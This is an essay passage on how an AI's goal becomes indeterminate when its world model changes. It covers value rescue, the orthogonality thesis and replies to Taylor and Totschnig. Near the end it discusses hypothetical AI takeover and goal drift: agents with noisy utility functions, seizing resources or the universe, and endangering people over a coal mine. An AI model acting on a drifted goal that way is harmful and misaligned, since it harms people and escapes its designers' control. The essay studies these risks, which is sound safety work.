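Suppose two readings of "carbon" remain after the type-6 machine has considered everything that might single out one mapping, including its samples, its history and the natural divisions among atoms. The narrow reading covers only carbon-12 and the wide reading covers every isotope. The machine still has to decide what to do with its coal. LaPorte thought that scientists in this position refine a word by deciding what it will mean. If goals work the same way, an agent that settles what its goal covers is making a choice, not discovering what it wanted all along.

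### Rescuing a value

Yudkowsky proposes a default rule for such cases in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines that people value warmth in the world around them for its own sake, so an illusion of warmth wouldn't satisfy them. Physicists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing moving particles doesn't feel like picturing anything warm, just as picturing atoms doesn't feel like picturing a friend.

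Yudkowsky's rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Under this rule, people who preferred warm summers to cold winters would go on preferring them after learning that heat isn't a basic ingredient of physics. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who concludes from this discovery that the universe contains no warmth is confusing a fact with a value judgement. They are assuming that only basic heat would be worth caring about, which no experiment could establish.

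He compares three agents:

- The confused agent has feelings about warmth, has learned the physics, and wants to resolve the tension between them.
- The agent that drops the value no longer cares about warmth and doesn't want to.
- The agent that keeps the value cares about the disordered motion of particles as people once cared about warmth.

Neither of the last two has any reason to become the other. Yudkowsky therefore admits that the confused agent can't use a desire for coherence to decide which of them to become. He presents his rule as a principle about what the agent should do, and supports it by appealing to the confused agent's own intuitions. He argues that it doesn't seem sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

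But choosing between these two agents is different from choosing what "warmth" refers to. Any theory of reference that lets "electron" refer would probably imply that "warmth" had referred to moving particles all along. An agent that drops the value can know what warmth is and no longer want it. The type-6 machine, by contrast, still wants carbon but doesn't know which atoms count as carbon. The distinction is less clear for people. Yudkowsky points out that children don't start with any rule for turning their emotions into a utility function, so a person who stops valuing warmth may not have had a definite goal to abandon.

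His rule also requires a decision about what to keep. Suppose someone believed the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and thought this fluid was what made warm things good. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the closest thing to it in modern physics, which might be electricity. They could also give up on warmth, or go back to the feelings they had before they heard of caloric and connect those to moving particles. Yudkowsky finds going back the most appealing, because the belief about caloric was a factual mistake. De Blanc's procedure couldn't do this, because it compares only the old model and the new one and has no information about what the agent wanted before it adopted the old one.

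Beliefs that don't rest on a mistake are harder cases. In another of his examples, Alice believes in private property and then realises that property consists of atoms, some of which her body constantly exchanges with the air. She could apply her theory unchanged to atoms, or start again from her feelings about ownership and effort. Arbital lists three possible policies: keep explicit moral theories unless this requires an enormous stretch, distrust theories that came from fragile reasoning, or keep only the original intuitions. Each policy is consistent, so coherence doesn't determine which to adopt either.

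Yudkowsky suggests asking what you would have come to value if you had always known the truth. This works well for heat, but for carbon the answer may depend on how the agent learned the truth, as it did for the two machines that first found carbon-14 in different places.

### One value and two kinds of thing

Yudkowsky's harder case is a community that values the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing, warmth. The community then learns from physics that the two are different, because a chili pepper on a plate is no hotter than the plate. By default, both would inherit the old value. But the discovery might also change how people feel about chili peppers, and he grants that it may then be unclear which physical things should inherit the old value.

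More is at stake in whether a chimpanzee is a person, which Arbital treats as a question about how much we should care about chimpanzees. It supposes that we already know all the relevant facts. Chimpanzees can work out means to ends and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no recursive language (language in which phrases can contain other phrases of the same kind). If people redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, the definition would imply an answer about chimpanzees, whether or not anyone had thought about the question.

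A translation map can contain a judgement like this without making it obvious, because the judgement takes the form of a probability. Suppose φ translates a chimpanzee as "person" with probability 0.3 and as "not a person" with probability 0.7. If the old utility function gave each person's welfare a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, ten chimpanzees would matter as much as three people. De Blanc's procedure would set the 0.3 for the sake of prediction, which is not a reason to care about chimpanzees to that extent.

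A machine that cares only about diamonds has no other values to help it decide about carbon-14, whereas people deciding about chimpanzees can draw on values such as fairness and a dislike of suffering. This is an important difference between the two questions, which Arbital describes as exactly analogous.

### Why the agent can't choose by results

Perhaps the machine could adopt whichever reading led to the best outcome. Suppose it has 100 units of natural carbon, of which 98.9 are carbon-12. Under the wide reading it would turn all the carbon into diamond, while under the narrow reading it would first separate the isotopes, losing a little carbon-12.

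| Reading the machine adopts | What it makes | Score on the narrow reading | Score on the wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 98 units of pure carbon-12 diamond | 98 | 98 |
| Wide | 100 units of natural diamond | 94.6 | 100 |

The natural diamond scores only 94.6 on the narrow reading because each carbon-13 atom also keeps its neighbours from counting. Each reading therefore comes out best when judged by its own scores. To decide which outcome is better, the machine needs utilities for states of the new model, and it can get them only from a mapping. If it used a second rule to choose the mapping, it would need a reason to prefer that rule, and so on.

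The machine also can't adopt the wide reading on the ground that 100 is more than 98. Doubling every utility on the narrow reading wouldn't change any choice the machine made under that reading, but it would turn the 98 into 196, which is more than 100.

Another option is to go back to the old model, in which the utility function still works. That model doesn't distinguish isotopes, so it predicts that trying to separate them will only waste two units of carbon. The wide reading therefore ranks higher. But this ranking depends on a prediction that the machine has since rejected, perhaps after watching the isotopes separate.

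This regress arises only when the machine tries to choose a mapping by its results. The machine could still examine its old samples or its designers' notes without ranking any outcomes, so the regress begins when that kind of evidence runs out.

Colthurst's meta-preferences would stop it if the designers had supplied a relevant one. For example, a preference for treating atoms with the same chemistry alike would favour the wide reading. The machine would then be discovering a consequence of something it already preferred. But meta-preferences also need interpreting. Carbon-13 reacts slightly more slowly than carbon-12 in many reactions, so somebody has to decide how similar two atoms must be to have "the same chemistry".

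Even standards of good reasoning can have this problem. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) notes that people judge beliefs and preferences as reasonable or unreasonable while assuming that each is a single kind of thing. Psychologists have found different types of both, partly by separating conscious from unconscious processing. Carrying the old judgements over to this new picture means balancing the old criteria for reasonableness against the new ones, and neither set seems to determine the right balance. Colthurst's preference for simplicity is less vulnerable, because it concerns the length and speed of programs, which a revolution in physics need not affect.

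### Reasoning towards a coherent goal

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) explains why it is puzzling that an agent could learn a final goal at all. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If a paperclip maximizer revises its goal to meet some further standard, meeting that standard was its real final goal. If it has no further standard, the revision is arbitrary and the maximizer hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

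People seem to learn what they want. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, we think his fundamental values have changed for the better. We could instead say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, but Petersen finds this unhelpful because "happiness" is too vague a goal. He doubts that there is a sharp line between working out what one's final goal is and finding specific means to a vaguer one. If Petersen is right, there may be no definite answer to whether Scrooge discovered or chose his new goal.

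Petersen answers the dilemma by using coherence as the standard, since coherence can guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. A goal that both required and prohibited paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres would fail this standard. So would a goal of making paperclips from a material that the agent believes doesn't exist. An agent's beliefs can therefore help specify its goal.

Unfortunately, coherence leaves a great deal open. The narrow and wide readings of "carbon" are both coherent, as are Yudkowsky's two settled agents. Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not make an agent ethical, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who consistently tries to maximize suffering. He therefore adds an argument about time:

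1. An agent's plans depend on the cooperation of its future selves. Hortense, an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, although she knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel. She is in effect at war with herself.
2. Software can copy and modify itself, so there is no sharp line between an agent's future self and its descendants. The agent should treat them all as continuing the same goals.
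3. By the same reasoning, the agent should see itself as continuing the goals of its predecessors, including its human designers.
4. A machine unsure what counts as a paperclip would therefore consider why its designers wanted paperclips, and would make useful ones.
5. There is also no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people. Making all these goals cohere is plausibly what ethical reasoning consists of.

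Petersen thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical for reasons like these. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to program in full, such as maximizing the number of paperclips of a precisely specified alloy, shape and size. He suggests that a change in the machine's basic ontology might complicate even these goals.

The third step is the least convincing. A machine's goal gives it a reason to want successors that share the goal, because they will help achieve it, but no similar reason to serve its predecessors. Petersen could reply that a machine with an unsettled goal has no definite goal that conflicts with what its designers wanted. That makes deferring to them a sensible way to break a tie, but a machine could be coherent without deferring. Deferring also wouldn't settle the question about isotopes if the designers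 were chemists who had never heard of neutrons.

### Acting on what the candidates share

The machine may not need to choose a reading. It could make diamonds only from carbon-12, which counts on both readings, and leave out the carbon-13, which is about 1.1 per cent of natural carbon. In the example above, it would then score 98 on either reading. It could do better by making separate diamonds from the carbon-13. If it recovered one unit, it would score 99 on the wide reading and still score 98 on the narrow one, where the extra work adds nothing.

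The readings agree on the value of pure carbon-12 diamond but disagree about whether making it is the best option, because natural diamond would have scored 100 on the wide reading. Preferring a guaranteed 98 is caution that neither reading requires. A more modest goal, such as making only 50 units of diamond, would avoid this difficulty because pure carbon-12 would satisfy the goal on either reading.

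With paperclips, a machine can lose much more by playing safe. Full-sized clips count on any reasonable reading, but if micron-sized clips count too, a machine that makes only full-sized ones gets about one 36-trillionth of the paperclips it could have made. Using half its steel for each kind would earn it at least half the maximum score on either reading.

In other cases, the candidates conflict and the agent can't split the difference. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, discusses one based on a machine that the philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined, called the Cabinet. Alpha is about to enter the Cabinet, and someone called Omega will come out. The Cabinet will alter Alpha so much that no fact settles whether Alpha and Omega are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars later if Alpha pays a small sum now,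 which he would otherwise spend on a last party. Williams assigns these utilities:

| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50 per cent chance of surviving, investing would have an expected utility of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. But he knows every relevant fact, so he has no probability to put into the calculation. He could weight the two columns equally anyway, which favours investing, or choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad, which favours refusing. The goal "as much mass as possible" raises the same difficulty for a machine with enough energy to accelerate its block close to the speed of light.

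Williams proposes that an act is permissible only if it is best on at least one reading, and that Alpha should choose at random among the permissible acts. He deliberately rules out compromises such as dividing the steel between two sizes of paperclip, which is best on neither reading. This seems too strict, since a machine that divides its steel avoids the risk of achieving almost nothing. But the machine would need a reason to give weight to both readings, and neither reading provides one.

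In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams says more about what such a choice involves. Suppose you said something at a party that was a borderline case of promising to vote for Mary. You remember exactly what you said, so more evidence wouldn't help. If one option is clearly permissible and the other is a borderline case, a moral agent will take the clearly permissible one. If neither is clearly permissible, you have to make a judgement that nothing further justifies but that commits you in future. By voting for Mary, you resolve to treat similar remarks as promises from then on. Nobody can criticise you for this without taking a side on the same unsettled question. Williams treats choices between conflicting values the same way in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*.

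This is a good description of what an agent does when it chooses a reading. If the type-6 machine resolves to count every isotope, its goal has a definite content on that point from then on. A copy that resolves to count only carbon-12 makes no mistake either. Resolving once also has a practical advantage over choosing at random each time, since a machine that kept switching readings might separate its isotopes one day and mix them again the next.

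### Values that survive by definition

Some people who discuss these problems online think that real values always survive a change of ontology, perhaps by definition. They point out that people went on valuing one another after they stopped believing in immortal souls, and that a child who expects cake and finds none hasn't changed what he values. On this view, if a supposed value disappears when someone learns more, it was only a means to something else or a rough stand-in for it. For example, a person who disapproves of betting might come to see every choice under uncertainty as a bet. If they then stop disapproving of betting but still dislike recklessness, the view implies that they had objected to recklessness all along.

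As a claim about psychology, this could be false. Some people lose their faith and find that they no longer care about things they had valued for their own sake. A defender could reply that those were never real values, but that would turn the claim into a stipulation about how to use the word "value", and no case could count against it.

The stipulation has odd results for artificial agents. Tegmark's machine was built only to get souls into heaven. If it stopped caring about souls when it learned that there were none, the stipulation would imply that it had never had any real values, although its goal had been clear and had guided everything it did. If it kept valuing souls, its value would have survived but would give it nothing to do.

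Lewis gives a more careful, philosophical version in *Dispositional theories of value*, where he defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. People can therefore be wrong about their values and correct themselves by learning more. But two copies of the type-6 machine could both learn all of nuclear physics and still disagree about carbon-14 because they had encountered it in different places. If both are in ideal conditions, the definition doesn't determine which is right. We also can't settle the disagreement by using the conditions each copy would endorse, since each is likely to approve of whatever process gave it its present goal.

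The word "survive" raises the same problem. Both copies can claim that their original value survived, one as a concern for all carbon and the other as a concern for carbon-12. To decide which is right, we would first have to know what the original value was.

A stricter definition would count a value as real only if it survives in the same form regardless of the order in which the agent learns things. Researchers could test this by adapting the simulated-chemistry experiment to teach copies of one agent the same physics in different orders. If the copies came to disagree about carbon-14, at least some of them would have acquired their answer while learning.

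## What indeterminacy implies for the orthogonality thesis

An agent that acquires part of its goal while learning physics doesn't fit the idea that goals and intelligence vary independently. Jessica Taylor used this point in 2024 to argue against the orthogonality thesis. She doubts that paperclips seem natural to very intelligent agents.

### Taylor's argument from ontological change

Taylor also rejects the opposite picture, in which all agents' final goals converge as the agents become more intelligent. In Taylor's view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without leading every agent to the same ones. One of several arguments for this concerns world models:

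1. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies.
2. The most natural way to state a utility function is in terms of an ontology.
3. An agent's intelligence and its utility function are therefore correlated, because both are connected to its ontology.
4. Nobody knows a satisfactory way to carry an old utility function over to a new ontology, and there may not be one.

The first three steps don't affect the weak form of the thesis, which requires only that a very intelligent agent could have the goal of making paperclips. But they conflict with a statistical reading, on which an agent's intelligence doesn't help predict its goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim about possibility from the statistical one and calls "orthogonality" a poor name. Many people seem to read the thesis statistically. In an online poll about what it implies, 14 of 16 respondents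 chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals.

The strong form is a claim about difficulty, which Taylor expresses in terms of the length of computer programs:

length of the agent's program ≈ length needed for its intelligence + length needed for its goal + a constant.

A correlation between what agents know and what they want doesn't alone contradict the orthogonality thesis. Only agents that know nuclear physics can want diamonds of pure carbon-12, so they are more likely to want them, but it might still be easy to build one that wants any other kind of diamond. The fourth step is more of a threat, because if an intelligent agent needs awkward extra machinery to keep an old goal, its program will be longer than the formula allows.

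The weak form of the thesis would be at risk only if some goals couldn't be carried over to a new world model at all. Taylor mentions this possibility for values incompatible with a realistic ontology. Tegmark's goal about souls is the obvious candidate, but a highly intelligent machine could still run a function that counts souls and always returns zero.

Taylor's main reason for the fourth step is that changes in physics rarely just add detail. If the new ontology agreed with the old one and only described things more finely, a structure-preserving map would connect them. But if someone's plan of a house has the wrong number of rooms and the wrong connections between them, they can line it up with the true plan only by distorting it. We could measure the distortion and choose the map with the least, as de Blanc did. Taylor thinks the choice of measure would be a preference, not something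 rationality settles. De Blanc's corridor example supports this, since a simpler measure of fit allowed a different map.

### Replies to Taylor

One participant in the discussion replied that the failure of existing proposals is only weak evidence that the problem has no solution, and that someone might still find a general algorithm for moving between ontologies. Taylor agrees that a satisfactory solution would undermine the argument. An algorithm that examines only the models could not solve the case of the two identical rooms, but greater intelligence did not cause that problem.

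The weak form doesn't need a general solution. A designer could give the type-6 machine a fixed translation rule, such as "carbon is whatever forms these bonds, and in doubtful cases use the wider reading". Machines of very different intelligence could follow this rule. It might not give the only correct reading of "make diamonds", but the weak form requires only that a possible agent has the goal, not that the goal is the best interpretation of an earlier one. The designer could also state the goal in terms that still apply after the world model changes, such as half adders, which the agent identifies by what they do. Such rules would still have gaps, though smaller ones.

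Whether the strong form holds depends on whether the translation rule counts as part of the goal. If it does, a longer rule makes the goal longer, and Taylor's formula still holds. If the goal is just "make diamonds", the agent needs the rule in addition to the goal, and the formula fails. Including the rule in the goal seems better, because without it the words don't determine what the agent would be trying to do with carbon-14. But then many of the goals people use to illustrate the thesis are incomplete descriptions, each covering several more precise goals.

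The correlation may also be small. Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, where 90 would mean independence, but admits that it is unclear what this number measures. Another participant guessed 60. Program length is a slightly more definite measure. A 100-bit translation rule would be a tiny addition to a program of several billion bits. But on the usual way of assigning probabilities to random programs, each extra bit halves the probability, so 100 bits would make the agent about 10³⁰ times less likely. That would be decisive if agents came from random programs, but design and training don't select programs that way, so the figure is little evidence about real machines.

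Yudkowsky's argument for the strong form compares an agent that wants paperclips with people whom aliens pay to make them. Taylor accepts the comparison but notes that both would eventually have to decide what counts as a paperclip. The people can treat this as a factual question about what the aliens will pay for, even if they can't find out the answer. But an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has no customer, so there may be no such fact. The comparison shows that pursuing a definite goal needn't be harder than working out how to achieve it, but the goal is definite here because the aliens decide what they will pay for.

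### Totschnig on meaning and validity

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig goes further in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), arguing that an AI with a general understanding of the world may well change its final goal as that understanding develops. He thinks the usual argument that agents will keep their final goals wrongly assumes that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes.

Totschnig's first reason concerns meaning. Petersen made an exception for goals that specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly, but Totschnig doubts that even these have a fixed meaning. A metre is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. That definition depends on "light", "vacuum" and "second", which depend on further terms, and all of them rest on theories that could be wrong. He asks how we would carry out an old instruction about phlogiston. We could try to do what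 its writers meant, which is impossible because phlogiston doesn't exist, or what they would have meant if they had known modern chemistry. He compares this to the dispute over how to interpret an old constitution.

Totschnig's second reason is that a general AI would understand that a goal has force only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He thinks this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

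The first argument does describe indeterminacy, since the wording of the phlogiston instruction doesn't settle which reading to follow. But Totschnig also claims that we can't predict how an AI will come to understand our words. This is our uncertainty, and it would remain even if one reading were correct. His metre example is weaker than the phlogiston one. Physicists who replaced the theory of light would presumably redefine the metre to be almost the same length, so a 33-millimetre paperclip would still be about 33 millimetres long.

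The second argument describes goal change. A machine that gives up making paperclips because it finds no value in them may know exactly what a paperclip is. The argument also assumes that the agent cares whether its goals are justified. But as someone pointed out in a later online discussion, people can know that their values are an accident of evolution and still care about the same things.

Dennis (2020) replied in the same journal with *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligent machine with a completely rigid concept of a paperclip, but she isn't convinced that this shows no such machine could exist. Her doubt is enough to defend the weak form of the thesis. She also distinguishes a utility function, which gives a machine a measurable quantity to maximize, from a goal in the everyday sense, which is more abstract. Totschnig's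 argument applies most clearly to everyday goals. A machine that maximizes the reading on a gauge has less to interpret, though like AIXI it may not have the goal its designers intended.

Dennis still expects that some AI systems will change their utility functions, for reasons unrelated to meaning. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so one that would never knowingly change its utility function might do so by mistake. Other agents may not simply maximize expected utility. She also describes an agent that adopts the goal of making paperclips in order to serve humanity and drops it once there are enough. An observer might mistakenly think that the agent's final goal had changed.

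### Keeping "paperclip" coherent

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but argues that such agents would tend to lose to competitors. One reason it gives is that the maximizer would have to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent through large changes of ontology, constantly translating between basic physics and a "leaky, macro-scale monkey-abstraction of bent wire". This would use resources that an agent seeking power or intelligence more directly could save.

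But the essay grants that a paperclip maximizer could translate its goal into a new world model, which presupposes that a translation exists. Its argument is therefore about how much effort a definite goal takes, not whether the goal is definite. Competitors that pursue power or intelligence would also have to translate their goals, since neither is an item in fundamental physics. One critic observed that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, including different directions in mathematics. An agent that wanted as much intelligence as possible would have to decide how to compare them, which looks harder than deciding whether micron-sized clips count as paperclips.

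Another critic objected that even the strong form is about what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not which goals are likely to win a competition. On that reading, the essay's argument about selection counts only against the statistical claim.

The most useful objection in the exchange was that people easily keep their goals when their ontology changes. Physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course on quantum mechanics. Someone replied that it depends on the change, since losing belief in a creator God can greatly change a person's goals. Changing one's mind about what a self is may also do so more often than learning what solid objects are made of.

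Both points seem right, and together they count against any simple link between the size of a discovery and its effect on goals. Quantum mechanics is an enormous change. On the interpretation the objector described, history branches, and each branch has a weight. A diamond maximizer could treat these weights as it used to treat probabilities. If an action led to 10 diamonds in a branch of weight 0.3 and 2 in a branch of weight 0.7, its value would be

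0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4,

just as it would have been if chance had picked one outcome. The machine would still prefer 5 diamonds for certain. If it counted the branches equally, the average would be 6 and it would choose the gamble. So the old goal does require a translation here, but the natural one leaves every choice as it was. Losing belief in God is a smaller change to physics but removes the object of some goals altogether.

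Lumpenspace replied that a physics course doesn't make students vastly more intelligent. The objector pointed out that Lumpenspace was abandoning part of the argument with this answer. If the students' goals would change only with a huge increase in intelligence, the increase itself might change them, and the change of ontology might be a side effect.

The essay names evidence that would count against its view, such as capable models preserving their literal training targets through major changes of ontology. Researchers would struggle to run this test because they would first need to know what the target meant in the new ontology, and the CoinRun agents show that even the original target can be unclear.

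*A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* also ties a goal's meaning to intelligence. A simple AI might identify cheese by shape and colour, while a more intelligent one might understand it as a digital asset. A reply suggests describing both agents from one fixed outside point of view. An observer who knows nuclear physics could then ask whether the type-6 machine ranks outcomes in the same way before and after it discovers isotopes. The observer can answer this when the machine's earlier behaviour settles the ranking. But the early machine couldn't tell carbon-12 from carbon-13, so its choices fit both readings of its goal, and the observer would also have to choose between them.

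### Would an agent with an indeterminate goal be harmless?

It might seem that an agent whose goal has lost its definite content has no reason to do anything, and so would do no harm. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, considered what could happen when methods like de Blanc's fail. He listed five outcomes:

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's rating of the danger |
|---|---|
| The agent can no longer make sense of the world | None, but very unlikely |
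| Its utility function is scrambled and it can't influence the score | Low |
| Its utility function is scrambled but it can influence the score | Very high |
| Its new function resembles the old one with a lot of noise | Maximal |
| Its new function resembles the old one with a little noise | High |

He thinks the first outcome is unlikely because an agent usually replaces its model as a result of its own observations and reasoning. The fourth is worse than the third because people might notice a completely bizarre goal but miss the errors in one that looked familiar. With only a little noise, some of the designers' safety precautions might still work.

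One of his examples is an agent built to maximize pleasure over time, which learns that moving clocks run slow. If someone with 40 happy years left by their own watch travelled at 0.87 times the speed of light, those years would last about 80 years by laboratory clocks. An agent that counted laboratory time would have a reason to send happy people away at high speed. If it counted each person's own time up to a fixed date, it would have a reason to stop people from moving at all, because travellers would experience less time before that date. The old goal may not determine which clock to use, but either choice would be terrible for the people involved.

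Only the first two outcomes on the list offer any safety. In the second, the new function might assign very different scores to arrangements of particles that the agent can't control individually. Every action would then have about the same expected score, and Armstrong expected the agent to become "catatonic".

One commenter thought this far too optimistic, because a program with undefined preferences still runs. For example, the agent might have built a subsystem to manage its memory, with some ability to plan. If the main goal stopped distinguishing between actions, this subsystem might end up directing the whole machine. The result would depend on the agent's design, and the remaining parts might still be organised enough to do harm.

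Another objection is that an agent whose score is merely very hard to influence might gather resources to find out whether it could influence it after all. Even an agent that cared only about moving one speck of dust on a planet that probably doesn't exist could have a reason to take over the universe in case the planet did exist. The arithmetic is the same as for the machine that still gives souls a tiny probability. Armstrong answered that he meant scores the agent could not influence at all. A commenter replied that an agent can always doubt that a score is beyond its influence, if only because its own hardware might be faulty.

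When several readings compete, the argument for harmlessness is even weaker, because the readings usually overlap a great deal. There may be no fact about whether carbon-13 counts toward the type-6 machine's goal, but on either reading twice as much coal makes about twice as much diamond. The machine therefore has the same reason as before to seize a second mine, which leaves the people living above the coal in as much danger.

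Some writers draw a narrower conclusion. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues that any AI able to do revolutionary science must be open to changes in its values, which would rule out a machine that took over the world to make paperclips. It adds that a machine too rigid to change would also be too limited to understand people well, so we could detect and destroy it. But the essay concedes that a more flexible machine could drift to an alien goal and be just as dangerous. Totschnig also thinks we needn't fear a paperclip maximizer, but he doesn't think we can hope to keep a superhuman AI under our control.

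An agent could be harmless if its designers had told it what to do when its preferences stopped making sense. Without such an instruction, its incoherent preferences would give it no more reason to shut down than to do anything else. The commenter who described the memory manager suggested an explicit preference for a quiet, harmless shutdown, but warned that the agent mustn't take this as an order to make the universe as quiet and harmless as possible. "Harmless" would also have to keep its meaning through the change of world model that made the rest of the goal incoherent.
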